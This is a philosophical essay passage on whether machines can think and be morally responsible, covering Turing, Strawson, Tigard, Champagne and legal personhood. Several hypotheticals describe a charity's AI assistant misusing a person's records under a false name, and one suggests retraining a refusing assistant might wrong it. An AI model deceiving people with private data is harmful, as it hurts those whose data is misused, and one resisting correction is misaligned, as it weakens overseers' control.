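Proudfoot finds the same pattern in Turing's remarks on free will. Ada Lovelace had written that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Turing reworded this as the claim that a machine can never surprise us, and replied that machines surprised him all the time. He admitted that many of these surprises proved nothing, because they came from his own hurried calculations. But he was inclined to say that a machine had originated something, as a pupil might, if a teacher who didn't know the details of its workings trained it with examples and it then did something interesting that the teacher hadn't anticipated.

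Proudfoot derives another criterion from this. A computer has free will if average educators who are teaching it to generalise from experience see it as the ultimate origin of its actions. A machine could meet this criterion even if earlier causes determined everything it did. Proudfoot notes that Turing didn't seem to think a random element would be enough to make a machine free.

The teacher's ignorance makes this criterion a poor guide to blame. A teacher who knew nothing about the landowner's scheme might well be surprised that the machine recommended Mill Lane for the bus depot, and might think the recommendation was the machine's own. A teacher who had read the landowner's emails would probably see it differently. Juries hear evidence because we prefer the response of a better-informed judge when we decide whom to blame.

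Turing had a reason to keep experts out of a test of thinking, because people tend to stop calling something thought once they can see how it works. But this is a reason to distrust only the effect of knowing how something works. A response-dependent account of responsibility would therefore need different observers from Turing's, and they would have to know the machine's history if its history matters. Frankfurt, Fischer and Gudmunsen disagree about whether it does, so defenders of the account would have to settle that dispute before choosing the observers.

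### Water and fool's gold

Wheeler agrees that Turing tied intelligence to our responses, but distinguishes two ways of doing this. One is to treat intelligence like colour, so that being intelligent is just seeming intelligent to the right people in the right conditions. The other is to treat it like water. People originally identified water by how it looked, felt and tasted, but they were referring to whatever lay behind those signs, which turned out to be H2O. A liquid with the same look and taste but a different chemistry wouldn't be water.

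According to Wheeler, Proudfoot is committed to the comparison with colour, because she holds that no facts about a machine's inner computation could establish that it thinks. Wheeler thinks Turing's view fits the comparison with water better. On this reading, the interrogator's verdict that the machine is intelligent is provisional. It rests on the assumption that the machine has the right kind of computation inside, and we can withdraw it if we discover that the machine doesn't.

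Comparing intelligence to water rather than colour avoids a possible circularity. We can explain redness by red sensations, but explaining intelligence by an interrogator's judgements relies on something that already requires intelligence. The comparison with water also makes better sense of mistakes. Suppose an engineer denies that a machine thinks, and her only reason is that she understands its program. If intelligence were like colour, she would be wrong simply because she isn't an average interrogator, which is a strange way for an expert to be wrong. If it is like water, she could be wrong about what intelligence consists in.

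Wheeler's view is less helpful if there is more than one way to produce intelligent conversation. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that look much alike, and we call both jade, but we do not call pyrite gold. If people and chatbots produce sensible replies by different procedures, we would still have to decide whether chatbots were like a second kind of jade or like pyrite.

On Wheeler's view, treating a machine as intelligent can't make it so. Our responses determine which property we mean by "intelligent", but not whether the machine has it. On a similar view of moral agency, we would start with people whom everyone counts as moral agents, find out what enables them to act rightly or wrongly, and look for the same thing in the machine.

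Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’*, leaves Wheeler's objection for a later paper but replies to several other critics. Peter Millican had suggested that Turing used "emotional" to mean prejudiced. Proudfoot answers that Turing dismissed some objections to machine intelligence as "purely emotional", but that this was a separate use of the word. Bernardo Gonçalves had objected that her criterion would be subjective and would encourage engineers to build machines that merely deceive. She replies that the game is designed to remove bias. It hides the machine's appearance, and because the interrogator also questions a human, any tendency to see a mind in everything should help both players equally.

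Shlomo Danziger read Turing as holding that machines are intelligent if society comes to see them that way. Proudfoot rejects this, since Turing thought it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think. On her reading, a machine's intelligence depends on how it appears to people in a carefully designed test, so a society wouldn't turn its machines into thinkers just by getting used to thanking and scolding them.

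### Resentment

The best-known attempt to base responsibility on our responses is P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. If someone treads on your hand out of contempt, it may hurt no more than if they did it by accident, but you will resent it much more. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and forgiveness *reactive attitudes*, which are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that other people show us.

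If someone steps on your hand because they didn't see it or because somebody pushed them, resentment is inappropriate on that occasion. If the person is a toddler or is severely deluded, it is inappropriate to resent them at all, at least for now, and we consider how to manage, treat or teach them instead. For Strawson, to be responsible is to be a proper target of reactive attitudes such as resentment, and we are entitled to these attitudes without first proving a theory of free will.

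Suppose the dead woman's son learns that the charity's assistant used her travel record under a false name, and he resents the assistant for it. Some of Strawson's readers think our practice of holding one another responsible determines who is responsible. If that practice grew to include machines, the son's resentment could be part of what made the assistant responsible. Others think resentment is out of place towards anything incapable of ill will or indifference, however many people feel it. On their view, the son would need to know what the assistant is capable of to tell whether his resentment is out of place.

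### The spy and the nurse

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, draws on Strawson to argue that we can hold machines responsible in some ways, which might help with the responsibility gap. Tigard doesn't claim that machines can be responsible in the full sense that people are. But our practices are flexible enough that we fine companies, which can't feel guilty. We might similarly correct or sanction a machine so that it does better, though Tigard notes that sanctions are less likely to work on a machine that is more intelligent than we are.

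Champagne (2021), in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, objects that being held responsible is not the same as being responsible. You become a murderer by murdering someone, whatever other people call you. In Champagne's example, officials arrest you on holiday in China and demand to know where you have hidden a secret briefcase. You truthfully say you don't know, but a spy would say the same. State television reports that you refused to cooperate, and more than a billion people blame you. Their blame doesn't make you guilty or give you any knowledge of where the briefcase is.

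This story refutes the view that blame is enough to create responsibility. But Strawson's followers can agree that you are innocent, because the viewers resent you for something you didn't do, and everyone accepts that resentment based on a false belief is mistaken. Champagne also says that robots, like you, lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy. The story doesn't show that robots lack these states, which is the point people disagree about.

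Champagne describes a real case in which a woman worked as a nurse in Quebec for twenty years, including in an operating room, until an official noticed that her age didn't match the one for her licence number. The health authority found no evidence that she had a nursing degree. Even if she had done the job well, people would still care that she wasn't a real nurse. Champagne expects them likewise to care whether a machine is really responsible.

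The example also supports the other side, because being a licensed nurse does depend on how other people respond. The licensing body could have made her a licensed nurse by giving her a licence, but that wouldn't have given her an education. Responsibility may have two similar parts. We could give a machine a place in our practices by deciding to hold it to account, but that decision couldn't give it whatever understanding it needs to deserve that place.

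Replying in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), Tigard accepts that AI is not close enough to us to have the same sorts of responsibility that we ascribe to one another, but maintains that responsibility is found mainly in the moral community, which now contains artificial agents. Tigard also points to Champagne's remark that once a jury has found you guilty, you are guilty, as though the verdict made it so. The remark is more a careless phrase than a real concession, since Champagne was assuming that the jury had used a proper method, and he says that any human judgement can be wrong. Champagne had also argued that the objective view of responsibility has "been around for too long" to be easily dislodged. Tigard fairly answers that Strawson's enormous influence shows otherwise, but a view's age and its popularity among philosophers don't settle whether it is true.

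### ELIZA and bad jokes

Strawson's followers therefore need a way to tell a fitting response from a mistaken one. David Shoemaker, whose work Tigard draws on, compared being blameworthy to being funny. Nothing would be funny if nobody had a sense of humour. But people laugh at jokes that aren't funny, because they are nervous or because their boss told the joke. A joke is funny only if it *merits* amusement, and on Shoemaker's view an act is blameworthy if it merits a kind of anger.

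People's attachment to simple chatbots is a good test of what "merits" means. Weizenbaum's secretary, who wanted to be alone with ELIZA, had watched him work on the program for months, so she presumably knew what it was. Wanting privacy wasn't necessarily a mistake, since people also want to be alone when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary is listening. She would have been mistaken to think that ELIZA sympathised with her, because sympathy requires some grasp of what the other person is going through, and ELIZA only matched key words.

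Turing had a similar experience with his chess program on paper. He said that playing against it gave him "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive". The feeling was real, but it was a mistaken response to a set of instructions. (Oddly, something alive was carrying them out.)

These cases suggest that an attitude fits its target only if the target has what the attitude responds to. Resentment responds to ill will or a lack of regard, so it fits a machine only if the machine is capable of regard for people. To find out whether the charity's assistant is capable of such regard, the son would need the same kind of evidence the judges were looking for when they tested it with the wheelchair records. Our feelings may explain why we care about responsibility and which facts about a machine are relevant to responsibility, but they can't create those facts.

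Treating someone as a moral agent can sometimes help make them one. Parents thank and scold small children before the children fully deserve it, and this is part of why the children come to deserve it. Strawson thought of this as a rehearsal that gradually turns into a true performance. Turing's plan to educate a simple machine as we educate a child relies on a similar process.

Scolding a chatbot usually has no such effect, because the model's parameters stay the same and it may retain nothing from the conversation the next day. Developers could use the scolding to train the model, but this might teach it why people object to what it did or only teach it to sound sorry. If the training did produce a moral agent, that would be because of what the model had learned, and its developers would still have to find out what that was.

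### Which practices should include machines?

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, propose that we stop arguing about whether machines are moral agents and instead ask how far we should include them in practices that normally assume every participant is a responsible agent. They think the debate has used its terms unclearly and inconsistently, and that the practical questions are becoming urgent.

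The charity could make several decisions in this way. It could require the assistant to give reasons whenever it refuses a request, let borrowers appeal against its decisions, and treat its promises to them as binding on the charity. These rules might benefit borrowers whether or not the assistant is a moral agent. But if the assistant apologises for misusing a record, the charity has to decide whether the son should accept this in place of an apology from the manager. An apology means little if it comes from something that couldn't have done wrong. So for some practices, we can't decide whether to include a machine without asking whether it is a moral agent, which is the question Behdadi and Munthe wanted to set aside.

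### Two kinds of mistake

Danaher's ethical behaviourism treats a machine's behaviour as evidence of its moral status, and doesn't imply that our responses give the machine that status. It concerns moral patients, and there is a practical reason it needn't extend to agents. If you aren't sure whether a robot can suffer, you can avoid kicking it, and you will usually lose little if it feels nothing. Blaming a machine in case it is an agent is riskier, because people may then stop looking for anyone else to blame.

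Companies would have an interest in encouraging this mistake. After a serious accident, a developer could withdraw the model and publish an apology written by it, while the managers who had removed its safeguards kept their jobs. People angry with the model might then be less angry with the managers.

Refusing to recognise a real agent could also do serious harm. Suppose a later version of the charity's assistant understands why it shouldn't release a borrower's travel history, and refuses to. If the manager regards the refusal as a malfunction, the developers may retrain the assistant until it complies, and nobody will consider whether it was right to refuse. If the assistant was a moral agent, they would also have treated it as faulty equipment when it deserved an answer.

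Letting people off is the more pressing danger at the moment, because we know that companies and their managers can be responsible, and we don't know this about any machine. We can avoid either mistake without making the other because, as Frankfurt observed, more than one party can be fully responsible for the same act. A regulator can hold a developer to account before deciding whether the machine is a moral agent, and a manager can listen to a machine's objections without excusing anyone.

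Legal personhood raises the same worry about people escaping blame. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026).

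The European Parliament had taken a more favourable view of legal status in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. One argument for this is that victims could claim compensation from a robot's own insurance or funds without working out which programmer, owner or operator was at fault. Companies are already legal persons, and courts can still punish directors who break the law, so personhood for robots needn't protect the people who make, own or operate them.

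Making a robot a legal person could protect its manufacturer, however, if the law let the manufacturer transfer its liability to the robot. People sometimes set up companies with hardly any assets so that anyone who wins a claim against the company gets little or nothing, and a manufacturer could do the same with an electronic person. Legislators could prevent this by keeping manufacturers liable as well. But they could also require manufacturers to insure their robots without making the robots persons, which would give victims much the same protection and avoid the danger that Leo described.

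A legislature could make robots legal persons without making them moral agents. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017, but nobody thinks the river does wrong when it floods.
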